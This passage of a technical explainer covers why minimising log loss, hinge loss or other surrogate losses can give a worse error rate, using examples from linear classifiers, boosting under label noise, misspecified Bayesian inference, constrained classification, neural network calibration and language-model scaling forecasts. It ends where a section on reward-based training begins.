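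With a slope of −2.29, the distant cases get a probability of 0.91 for their true class. The near cases get 0.49, just below 1/2, so the model mislabels them. This adds very little log loss, because each near case has a loss of 0.716, barely more than the 0.693 from a model that predicts 1/2 for everyone. Labelling the near cases confidently and correctly would take a slope of about 100, and each distant case would then have a loss of 100. No line with a slope of zero or more has a log loss below 0.693.

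Recalibration helps only if it can reverse the order of the predictions. All four groups have different predicted probabilities, so an ideal recalibration map would label every case correctly. Isotonic regression can't map 0.49 to a higher probability than 0.51, so it assigns 1/2 to all the cases with those predictions, and half of them still get the wrong label.

### When does the slope turn the wrong way?

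Suppose a share ν of the cases are distant ones, at x = 1 or −1, and the rest are near ones, at M or −M. For any loss φ of the score, the average loss is

νφ(−w) + (1 − ν)φ(Mw)

and its slope at w = 0 is

−φ′(0) × (ν − (1 − ν)M)

Any convex loss useful for classification has a negative slope at zero, so −φ′(0) is positive. If ν is greater than (1 − ν)M, the average loss rises as w increases from zero. By convexity, it stays above its value at zero for every positive w, so the best w is negative. In the example, ν is 0.1 and (1 − ν)M is 0.018, so the condition holds. With M = 0.02, a 2% share of distant cases would be enough.

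Each case affects the slope in proportion to its distance from zero, but that distance makes no difference to the error rate. There are one ninth as many distant cases as near ones, but they are 50 times as far from zero.

The argument uses only the convexity of φ and its slope at zero, so it also applies to the hinge loss. Minimizing the hinge loss gives a slope of −1, which also gets 90% of the labels wrong. Since ν can be as small as we like if M is smaller still, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for any convex loss, the worst-case error rate is arbitrarily close to 1, even when some line makes almost no errors.

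Unlike log loss, the Brier score of a logistic model is not a convex function of its linear score. As the slope grows, the average Brier score falls towards 0.10, because even a distant case has a Brier score of at most 1. No line with a negative slope gets below 0.225. The model with the best Brier score in this family therefore makes the fewest errors, while the one with the best log loss makes nine times as many. But training might not find the first model. Starting from a slope of zero, small steps that reduce the Brier score lead to a slope of about −1.6, where the Brier score is 0.235 and any further small step raises it. Convex losses have no local minima worse than the global one, which is a large part of their appeal, since finding the line with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general.

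### Guarantees when there is a margin

The example depends on most cases being very close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also study what happens when a good line leaves some room. Suppose the features are scaled so that no case is further than 1 from the origin. For some line, a share ν of the cases are either on the wrong side or within a distance M of it, and all others are on the right side and at least M away. Then the line with the lowest hinge loss has an error rate of at most

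(1/M + 1) × ν

To prove this, we can scale the scores of the good line so that they equal 1 at distance M, which keeps them between −1/M and 1/M. Its hinge loss is then zero for every case outside the share ν and at most 1 + 1/M for each case within it, so its average hinge loss is at most ν(1 + 1/M). The line with the lowest hinge loss can't have a higher average. Since every wrong label has a hinge loss of at least 1, that line's error rate is also at most ν(1 + 1/M).

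The hinge loss's bound is within a factor of two of the best possible for any convex loss. For each convex loss, Ben-David and colleagues construct data on which the error rate is at least half that bound (or 1/2, if that is smaller). Squared and exponential losses have much worse guarantees, because their penalties grow faster as a score gets further on the wrong side. If M = 0.001 and ν is one case in 100,000, the error rate is at most 1% with the hinge loss, but it can be 7.8% or more with the squared hinge loss and 12.5% or more with the exponential loss. The lower bound for log loss grows at about the same rate as that for the hinge loss, since both losses eventually rise in a straight line.

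In the four-group example, M is 0.02 and ν is 0.1, so the hinge bound is 5.1, or 510%, and guarantees nothing.

### Random label noise

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that mislabelling at random can have a similar effect to the distant cases in this example, which look deliberately placed. They study boosting, which builds a score by adding up weighted simple classifiers, with losses that are convex and smooth and that fall towards zero as the score improves. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the losses behind the boosting methods AdaBoost, MadaBoost and LogitBoost as examples.

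Their dataset has four examples, all of class 1, with two features. The score is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, without a constant. One example lies at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. Any line with a₁ above zero and a₂ = 0 labels all four correctly, and without noise, boosting finds a line that does so. Now flip each label with the same probability, say 10%. The true class probability becomes 0.9 for every example, so the Bayes label is still class 1 for all of them. For γ = 0.01, the weights with the lowest log loss give these predictions:

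| Examples | Position | η after noise | p | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.91 | right |
| One | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.9 | 0.72 | right |
| Two | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.9 | 0.46 | wrong |

A large a₁ would add a lot of log loss because a tenth of the copies of the example at (1, 0) have the wrong label. With a₁ at about 2.3, the first feature adds only 0.02 to the scores of the other three examples, so their scores depend mostly on a₂. Raising a₂ lowers the loss on correctly labeled copies of the example at (0.01, 0.05) and raises it on those of the two at (0.01, −0.01). The best a₂ is large enough to mislabel those two, because the single example's second feature is five times as large in magnitude as theirs. The resulting log loss is 0.568, compared with at least 0.588 for any weights that label all four examples correctly. The error rate on the noisy labels is 50%, although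 10% is possible.

Long and Servedio prove that for every loss of this kind and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a γ for which the classifier again misclassifies half the original examples. Neither stopping the boosting early nor limiting the total size of the weights prevents this.

### Is the loss to blame, or the family?

Hundreds of later papers cited this result, mostly as a reason to distrust convex losses or boosting. Reid and Williamson were unsure whether the loss, the algorithm or both were at fault. In *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour, Nock and Williamson attribute the problem to the linear family rather than the loss or the algorithm.

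Minimising log loss does no better here than a coin toss, even though log loss is strictly proper and the Bayes label is class 1 for all four examples. They extend this negative result to proper losses that treat the classes asymmetrically, and find that minimising these can even mislabel more than half the examples. But when they use the same boosting recipe and losses to build decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, symmetric losses, including log loss, lead to the Bayes prediction at any noise rate below 1/2. Small experiments with four losses confirmed both results. The linear classifiers dropped to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough, while the trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers always predicted η.

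A tree needs no splits for these data, because it starts by predicting a single probability for everyone, and 0.9 is exactly right. A linear classifier with a constant term could also predict 0.9 for everyone. But the failure doesn't depend on leaving out the constant. If we add a mirror image of each example, at −x and with the opposite class, the best constant is zero by symmetry, and the two examples at (0.01, −0.01) still get the wrong label.

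Long and Servedio had already explained why their result doesn't contradict the guarantees for unrestricted families. With a linear score, the model must choose between many errors that each add a small loss and a few that each add a large one. An unrestricted model could give every example the same low confidence, so that each noisy label would add the same small loss. Mansour and colleagues collected dozens of works that cite the result, and only one, by Schapire, alludes to the fact that the family is limited.

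Mansour and colleagues are right that convex losses and boosting can cope with this noise. But the failure comes from the combination of loss and family, and changing either can fix it. In the four-group example, minimizing the Brier score selects a good line from the same family. They accept that someone who wants a linear classifier, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, may have to give up using a proper loss, and perhaps a convex one.

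### Bayesian prediction under a wrong model

More data would not help in either example, since the calculations already use the exact distribution. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, show that Bayesian methods can also keep failing however much data they have. A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of the candidate models, weighting each model by its prior weight times the probability it gave to the observed labels. The minimum description length (MDL) principle picks the model that allows the shortest combined description of the model and the labels. Both methods favor models that give the observed labels a high probability, and therefore have a low log loss.

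In Grünwald and Langford's construction, one good classifier errs at random in 20% of all cases. Infinitely many bad classifiers, each with its own yes-or-no feature, err in 36%. The bad classifiers are all correct on the easy cases, which make up 28% of the total. On the other 72%, each is wrong half the time, independently of the others. To turn a classifier into a probability model, they make the common assumption that it errs equally often at every x. The assumption is false here because some cases are easy and others are hard.

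After n training cases, about 0.72n have been hard, and a bad classifier has guessed all of them correctly with probability 2^(−0.72n). Among the first 2^(0.72n) or so bad classifiers, we can expect to find one with a perfect record. If the prior weight of the k-th classifier is roughly 1/k, naming this one takes about 0.72n bits. The good classifier is cheap to name, but describing its errors takes

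−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.722 bits per case

or 0.722n bits in total. The bad classifier with the perfect record therefore wins by a small amount per case, and its lead grows with n. On new cases it errs 36% of the time. With more data it makes errors and loses its lead, but another bad classifier with a perfect record takes its place. The largest possible gap in constructions of this kind is about 16 points, which occurs when the good classifier errs in 20% of cases, as here.

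The Bayesian forecasts' long-run average log loss is never higher than the good classifier's 0.722 bits per case. This also limits their error rate. When a label is wrong, the forecast gave the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss for that case is at least one bit. On average, the forecasts therefore can't be wrong in more than 72.2% of cases.

Grünwald and Langford warn that their result covers only some versions of Bayesian and MDL inference and requires a prior that declines slowly. A simple method that minimises a bound on the error rate does find the good classifier. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) calls their models "quite artificial" but notes that Grünwald and van Ommen found the same problem in 2017 in a more natural setting, linear regression. With finitely many sub-models, MDL eventually picks the best one, but it may pick an arbitrarily bad one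 even with quite a lot of data. One remedy is to raise the probabilities of the data to a power, learned from the data, before combining them with the prior.

### What a bound for a restricted family can promise

The earlier bounds on excess error compare a model with η, which may be far outside its family. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that a guarantee for the family of all functions is not relevant to learning with a smaller one. The newer alternative, an H-consistency bound (H is the usual symbol for the family, or hypothesis class), compares the model with the best in its own family. It has the form

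error − lowest error in the family + gap for the error rate
≤ Γ(loss − lowest loss in the family + gap for the loss)

where Γ is an increasing function. For log loss with two classes, we can use Γ(z) = √(2z), as in the bound for unrestricted families.

The gaps are the minimisability gaps mentioned earlier, which measure how much the lowest achievable loss rises when one model must be used for every x instead of the best one for each x. In the four-group example, no single line has a log loss below 0.654. With a different line for each x, the loss could be as close to zero as we liked, so the gap for log loss is 0.654. The gap for the error rate is 10 percentage points, since one line makes at least 10% errors and separate lines would make none.

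Logistic regression reaches the lowest log loss in the family, so the bound becomes

error − 0.10 + 0.10 ≤ √(2 × 0.654) = 1.14

which permits any error rate at all. The sharpest possible Γ for log loss lowers the limit only to 98.7%. The actual error rate is 90%, so the bound is weak because the situation really is bad, and not because of a loose proof.

Mao and colleagues stress that reaching the lowest loss in the family does not generally guarantee the lowest error rate in it, citing Ben-David and colleagues for the linear case. They also show that, under general assumptions, any bound of this type must include such gaps. The choice of loss can still help, because the size of the gap depends on the loss as well as on the family and the data.

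A loss without the guarantee for unrestricted families may even be the better choice for a restricted family. Zhong reports that in Long and Servedio's 2013 experiments, some losses without the general guarantee did much better than one with it. The letter-recognition results in the previous section fit this pattern, since the only one of the three hinge losses with the guarantee did worst.

### Constraints on who gets which label

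Sometimes the restriction comes from a law or policy rather than from computation. A lender might have to approve every applicant who has a higher income than someone it approved. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) covers such rules, along with rules that require equal approval rates for two groups or a decision simple enough to explain. The Bayes labels may violate the rule, so the aim is the lowest error rate among the labellings it allows.

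Consider three income levels, where class 1 means that the applicant would repay.

| Income level | Share | η | Bayes label | Extra errors from the other label | Extra hinge loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.9 | 1 | 16 points | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| Middle | 60% | 0.3 | 0 | 24 points | 0.24 | 0.049 |
| High | 20% | 0.9 | 1 | 16 points | 0.16 | 0.074 |

The Bayes labels are "approve" for the low and high levels and "reject" for the middle one, a combination the rule forbids. Approving only the high level mislabels the low level and adds 16 percentage points to the Bayes error of 22%. Approving everyone mislabels the middle level and adds 24 points. The best permitted choice is therefore to approve only the high level, with an error rate of 38%.

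Suppose the scores can be anything, as long as the labels obey the rule. A group that must get the wrong label then gets a score at or just beside zero, and its extra loss is that of a score of zero. For the hinge loss, this is |2η − 1|, exactly the increase in the group's error rate, so minimizing the hinge loss also leads to approving only the high level. For log loss, it is roughly (2η − 1)²/2, so a wrong label adds disproportionately more loss for a clear-cut group. Minimizing log loss therefore means mislabeling the larger, less certain middle group instead. The resulting model approves everyone and has an error rate of 46%.

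Kitagawa and colleagues prove that when the constraint applies only to the labels, the hinge loss and its multiples are the only surrogate losses that always lead to the best permitted labelling. Log loss, squared error and exponential loss lack this guarantee whenever the constraint excludes the Bayes labels. The result also holds when some mistakes are worse than others, and when deciding who should receive a treatment.

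The hinge loss keeps its advantage only when the scores are unrestricted. If the score must also be a linear function of income level (0, 1 or 2), a score of 1 for everyone has the lowest hinge loss, and this again approves all applicants. A line that crosses zero between the middle and high levels would give the best permitted labels, but its hinge loss is higher. The four-group example has the same problem. Kitagawa and colleagues therefore work out which restrictions on the scores are harmless. One requires scores to lie between −1 and 1 and never fall as income rises. This gives the right labels here, and linear programming can find the scores quickly.

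Minimising log loss also gives the right labels if the model's scores must never fall as income rises. The model then predicts 0.45 for both the low and middle levels and 0.9 for the high level. Under this constraint, the function that minimises one strictly proper loss minimises all proper losses, including the error rate. Hinge loss therefore has less of an advantage in monotone classification in practice than the theorem suggests, because few people would constrain the labels without also constraining the scores.

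### When does the problem disappear?

If the family contains η, the model with the lowest log loss predicts η and picks the Bayes labels. A family can also be rich enough for the data at hand. In the four-group example, adding x³ as a second feature is enough. The score 500x − 1,000x³ is about 10 at x = 0.02 and −500 at x = 1, so it labels all four groups correctly with almost no loss. Mao and colleagues note that the minimisability gaps are zero when a single model in the family does as well as separate models for each x, and they consider such cases particularly relevant to large neural networks. But a richer family usually needs more data, because its predictions vary more from one training set to the next.

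A model can sometimes reach the lowest error rate without matching η. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the labels, so a linear classifier only has to get the direction of its weights right. *Classification as Direction Recovery* (Vijaykumar and Lazar Reich, 2022) uses this to tighten the usual bounds on excess error. It also gives an example of a restricted family that misses the lowest loss but still reaches the lowest error rate. If the true relation is linear, and the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, limiting the size of the weights in a least-squares fit shrinks them all by the same factor, so every label stays the same. With correlated features, the limit can also change the direction of the weights. In the four-group example, minimizing log loss gives weights with completely the wrong direction, so rescaling them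 couldn't lower the error rate.

If some line labels every case correctly, minimising log loss, hinge loss or exponential loss over all lines will find such a line. Squared error can still mislabel some cases, because it also penalises scores that are far on the correct side. The other three losses can favour a line that makes far more errors than another only if there are cases that no line in the family can fit, and those cases are far from the boundary. If they make up 10% of the data, as in the four-group example, they must be more than 9 times as far from the boundary as the others. If they make up 1%, they must be more than 99 times as far. Limiting x to values between −0.1 and 0.1 before training would therefore restore the positive slope. So would moving a tenth of the near cases out to x = 1 or −1 with their labels unchanged, because they would then favour a positive slope more strongly.

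Real datasets rarely have nearly all their well-behaved cases close to the boundary, so practitioners need not expect error rates of 90% from logistic regression. But a few extreme values with the wrong labels are common, for example when someone enters an amount in the wrong currency. Long and Servedio also cite several experiments in which AdaBoost did badly on noisy data. A moderate loss of accuracy from a poorly placed line is much more plausible than a collapse, and it is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in the log loss. An easy way to look for it is to compare the error rate with that of a more flexible model, or of the same model after limiting extreme feature values.

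## Why do log loss and error rate move apart while a neural network is trained?

The examples so far compared finished models, but log loss and error rate can also move in opposite directions while a single model is being trained. A neural network usually goes through its training cases many times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each epoch, practitioners can measure both log loss and error rate on cases the network wasn't trained on. The error rate on these cases often keeps falling long after the log loss has started to rise.

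The table shows how this can happen with two classes and 100 test cases.

| | Early epoch | Later epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the right label | 90, with probability 0.80 on the true class | 91, with probability 0.99 |
| Their total log loss | 20.1 | 0.9 |
| Cases with the wrong label | 10, with probability 0.30 on the true class | 9, with probability 0.005 |
| Their total log loss | 12.0 | 47.7 |
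| Average log loss | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Average Brier score | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Error rate | 10% | 9% |

The later network makes one fewer error, but its log loss is about 50% higher. Its nine errors account for 98% of that loss. The Brier score hardly changes, because its penalty for a wrong prediction is at most 1, however confident the network is.

### Why the scores keep growing

If s is the score in favour of a case's true class, the log loss for that case is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which falls as s rises but never reaches zero. Once the network labels every training case correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers every case's loss. For example, doubling a score of 4.6 raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 and cuts the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001. No finite scores minimise the loss, so they tend to keep growing as training continues unless something limits them.

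On test cases, larger scores also increase the network's confidence in its wrong labels. If every score of the later network in the table grew by another 1%, no label would change, but the total log loss would fall by 0.04 on the 91 right cases and rise by 0.47 on the nine wrong ones. Training also changes the relative sizes of the scores, though, which can correct a few labels while the log loss is rising.

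In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. At epoch 250 they cut the size of the training steps to a tenth, and both the test error and the log loss dropped immediately. The log loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They describe the network as overfitting the log loss without overfitting the error rate.

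In Guo and colleagues' experiments, deeper and wider networks made fewer errors but were more overconfident. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also limits the scores, reduced overconfidence, and increasing it kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. They don't claim to have shown what causes the miscalibration, but these results fit the explanation above.

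"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" says that the network gains accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities", but this trade is avoidable. On most of the paper's datasets, rescaling the scores after training with temperature scaling removed much of the overconfidence without changing any predicted labels.

The same thing happens when people adapt a language model to a small dataset. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) trained versions of the language model BERT to detect stigma about stuttering in Turkish text. In two sets of runs, the validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but the F-measure averaged over the classes peaked at epoch 15 in one and epoch 11 in the other, so the rising loss did not mean the predicted labels were getting worse. The F-measure changed little after the first few epochs, so stopping at epoch 4 would have lowered it only slightly.

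### Newer architectures

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become less calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Some of the newest classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older ones, especially the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which, unlike earlier image networks, don't use convolutions.

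Within most families, the old pattern was weaker but still present. Larger models and models trained for longer made fewer errors but had slightly higher calibration errors. The amount of training data made little difference to calibration. For one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues therefore think that architecture matters a great deal. On unfamiliar images, however, larger models were better calibrated.

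### When is a trained network calibrated?

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical explanation for well-calibrated networks in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A model is perfectly calibrated when no change that depends only on its predicted probability p can lower its proper loss. They prove an approximate version of this for simple changes. For the Brier score, these changes replace p with p + h(p), where h(p) never changes faster than p and p + h(p) stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the average Brier score that such a change can achieve.

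They measure miscalibration by the largest average of (y − p) × h(p) over all functions h that have values between −1 and 1 and never change faster than p. This is the smooth calibration error, and it is zero only for a calibrated model. The two quantities limit each other:

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

To see why, expand the square in the new Brier score. The change in the average score is

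−2 × average of (y − p)h(p) + average of h(p)²

The second term is never negative, so the Brier score can fall by at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the other inequality, take any permitted h and let m be the average of (y − p)h(p). Adding m × h(p) to p lowers the Brier score by at least 2m² − m² = m², and cutting off results below 0 or above 1 can't raise it. So if no simple change can lower a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss when the changes are applied to the model's scores.

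The theorem does not cover how well a model separates the classes. The base-rate forecaster, which does not separate them at all, has a post-processing gap of zero. In one of the paper's examples, logistic regression is badly miscalibrated but still reaches the Bayes error of 25%. The classes are equally common, and the single feature x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in class 0 and from −1 to 3 in class 1. The true probability η of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Just below x = 1, logistic regression predicts about 0.81, although η is 1/2. Its error is still the lowest possible because its predictions cross 1/2 at x = 0, where both labels are equally good.

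Logistic regression can't correct its own miscalibration because its scores must be linear in x. A deep network can represent most simple changes to its output with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suspect that after good training, few such changes would still improve the output. They call this part of the explanation informal.

The data also matter. The theorem requires that simple changes can't lower the loss on new cases, but training only reduces the loss on the training cases. The image networks that Guo and colleagues studied had learned small training sets almost perfectly, so the two losses were very different. A large language model that sees each text only once is always training on new text, so its training loss is in effect a test loss. If its scores grew too large, the loss on the next batch would rise and training would shrink them again.

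Many such models are well calibrated after this first stage of training, called pretraining. Berta and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task by going through a smaller dataset several times, often brings the overconfidence back. Reinforcement learning is a different case, covered in the next section.

### Stopping at the right epoch

Practitioners often keep the version of a network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, a method called early stopping. Berta and colleagues argue that this picks the wrong epoch, because calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different points in training. Since temperature scaling can remove most of the calibration error afterwards, they would choose the epoch with the lowest refinement error.

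Consider two epochs of a two-class network that is equally confident in all its labels.

| | Probability of the picked label | Share right | Log loss | Log loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 20 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Epoch 60 | 0.99 | 93% | 0.332 | 0.254 |

Ordinary early stopping selects the network at epoch 20. But the network at epoch 60 makes fewer errors, and once its probabilities are lowered to 0.93, it also has a lower log loss.

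The refinement error is hard to measure because the ideal recalibration map is unknown. Berta and colleagues approximate this error with the validation loss after temperature scaling, which they recalculate at every epoch. This adds little computation because temperature scaling fits only one number, and the log loss is a convex function of that number. They credit Ranjan and colleagues with finding in 2024 that choosing the epoch by a loss measured after such adjustments improves both image classifiers and instruction-tuned language models, and their own contribution is to explain why.

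They trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs each time. The table compares the two stopping rules, both with temperature scaling applied at the end.

| Network and dataset | Log loss, stopping on log loss | Log loss, stopping on refinement | Error rate, stopping on log loss | Error rate, stopping on refinement |
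|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 26.8% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 21.6% | 21.5% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The gains were modest. The log loss improved by up to about 4%, and the error rate clearly fell only on CIFAR-10, by roughly a tenth. On CIFAR-100 the new rule improved the probabilities but barely changed the error rate. Stopping on validation accuracy gave nearly the same error rates but usually a slightly worse log loss. The paper's opening plot shows the two minima far apart, but Berta and colleagues switched off weight decay for that run to make the effect more visible.

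They also tested the method on 196 tabular datasets, such as customer or medical records, using boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, stopping on refinement usually lowered the log loss. It also gave better accuracy on average than stopping on log loss, and sometimes better accuracy than stopping on accuracy, perhaps because accuracy on a small validation set is noisy. The results were much less clear on smaller datasets, and Berta and colleagues warn that their estimate can overfit a small validation set.

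On average, log loss reached its best value first, the Brier score later, and accuracy was among the last measures to do so. One would expect this order because log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, and accuracy penalises them least.

### Why the two minima differ

Berta and colleagues also show that the minima differ in a case simple enough to calculate. Two equally common classes have normally distributed features with the same spread, and a linear classifier turns the features into a score. Within each class the scores are then normally distributed too. Let v be their standard deviation, and let a be the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations. The error rate is

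error rate = Φ(−a/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The refinement error also depends only on a, and both fall as a grows. The model is calibrated exactly when v = a.

For example, when a = 2.56, the error rate is 10%, and the probabilities are right if v is also 2.56. Doubling every score doubles v but leaves a unchanged, and a prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.988. Temperature scaling can always restore v = a, but it can't increase a.

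During training, v and a need not reach their best values together. Berta and colleagues prove this for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, when the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of training cases and both are very large. A strong penalty acts much like stopping training early. In their main example, the Bayes error is 10% and there are half as many features as cases. Choosing the penalty by refinement and rescaling afterwards lowers the log loss by 2% compared with choosing it by log loss. In other settings the reduction reaches 25%.

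The features affect whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error almost always does so first as the penalty is relaxed. The same order occurs when image networks are trained. If a few informative features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error usually reaches its minimum first. In that case, stopping at the lowest log loss would mean training for too long.

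### Language models that reread their data

Good text is in limited supply, so developers of language models increasingly consider repeating it, which brings back the conditions for overfitting. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), models of one size, trained repeatedly on fixed collections of web text, reached their lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs. Validation loss then rose while training loss kept falling. On the same amount of text, larger models reached their lowest validation loss sooner.

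A rise in validation loss doesn't necessarily make the model's answers worse. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion or more parameters on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for 96 epochs. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests could keep improving while the validation loss rose. The researchers attribute this to a widening gap in log loss between the right and wrong options. Suppose the log loss of the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while that of its closest rival rises from 2.2 to 4.0. The model now gives both answers a lower probability, but the right one leads by a much wider margin.

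Ni and colleagues also compared training texts of low, medium and high quality. Better text led to better test results, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. They attribute this to overconfidence. Another possible reason is that the medium-quality text was more similar to the validation text, which came from a different collection than the training text.

Log loss is a better guide to error rate when something limits overconfidence. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used stronger regularisation, such as weight decay, and averaged the predictions of several models trained on only 200 million tokens. The researchers chose their methods by validation loss and tested them on three question-answering benchmarks only at the end. The benchmark results followed the loss closely, and the best group of models beat the best unregularised model by over 9% on average.

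### Forecasting accuracy from loss

Developers want to know how accurate a large model will be before they pay to train it. Pretraining loss falls quite predictably as models, data and computing power grow, so developers usually start by using a power law to predict the loss from the planned amount of computation. They then convert that loss into accuracy on a benchmark, using an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models. The second step has been much less reliable than the first.

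*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty of predicting accuracy on multiple-choice tests to the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.05 and the most likely wrong answer 0.03, while a larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.12. The log loss of the right answer falls from 3.0 to 2.3, but only the small model answers correctly. Accuracy also depends on how the probability of each wrong option changes, which the average loss doesn't measure.

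One study examined five families of language models on twelve benchmarks, question by question. For about 90% of the questions in a school science set, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. Counting only the listed options, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, lowered that share to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy didn't solve the problem, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

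Accuracy can even fall while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a small model, Pythia 160M, on a task that requires choosing between two names to complete a sentence. Between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, the model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80, while its accuracy on the task dropped below the 50% expected from guessing and then recovered. A single task has almost no influence on the average loss over all text.

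Validation loss and accuracy seem to track each other much more closely when results are averaged over several tasks. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve when average accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against validation loss. For harder benchmarks, on which small and medium-sized models do little better than chance, the paper measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. The single curve is good evidence that loss tracks general ability among similar models, but weaker evidence about any one benchmark or about models that differ more. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical pretraining loss performed substantially differently on other tasks.

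Several recent methods therefore use more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to predict future accuracy from a model's probabilities for individual tokens and its past benchmark results. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty z, and in the simplest version

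probability given to the right option = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

In a study of 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions, Truong and colleagues found that θ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Once the questions' difficulties are known from other models' answers, 50 questions per benchmark are enough to estimate how a new model improves with scale. But Truong and colleagues mainly predict the average probability of the right option, so they avoid the hardest step, which is getting from probabilities to labels.

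Other researchers predict accuracy without using the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation if the ratio of training tokens to model size stays fixed. Fitting such a law requires small models that already get some questions right, but small models often score close to zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extend.

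Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models hints. A hint might be the first part of a worked solution, a worked solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that fail without it, and adding help has much the same effect as making the model larger. The researchers fit one S-shaped surface to accuracy as a function of model size and amount of help, then use it to predict how accurate a large model will be without help.

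On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with 10²³ computing operations had an accuracy of 25.9%. A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations was within 3 percentage points of that figure, while a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

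The most accurate GSM8K forecast needed a stronger model that had seen the solutions, which won't be available for problems that no existing model can solve. The main comparison also leaves out cases where every model in a family already scored above zero without hints. Ordinary forecasts have a trend to follow in those cases, so hints probably offer less of an advantage.

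## What happens when a language model is rewarded only for right answers?

We can treat a language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible answers to a question. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives the i-th answer, and ηᵢ the true probability that this answer is right. (A factual answer is simply right or wrong, so ηᵢ is a share here. Among questions that look alike to the model, it is how often the i-th answer is right.)

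Developers first pretrain a language model to minimise log loss on text. In a later stage, the model attempts problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks each final answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase its average reward. This stage lowers the error rate, but it no longer trains the model's probabilities to match the true ones.

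### Sampling an answer or taking the most probable one

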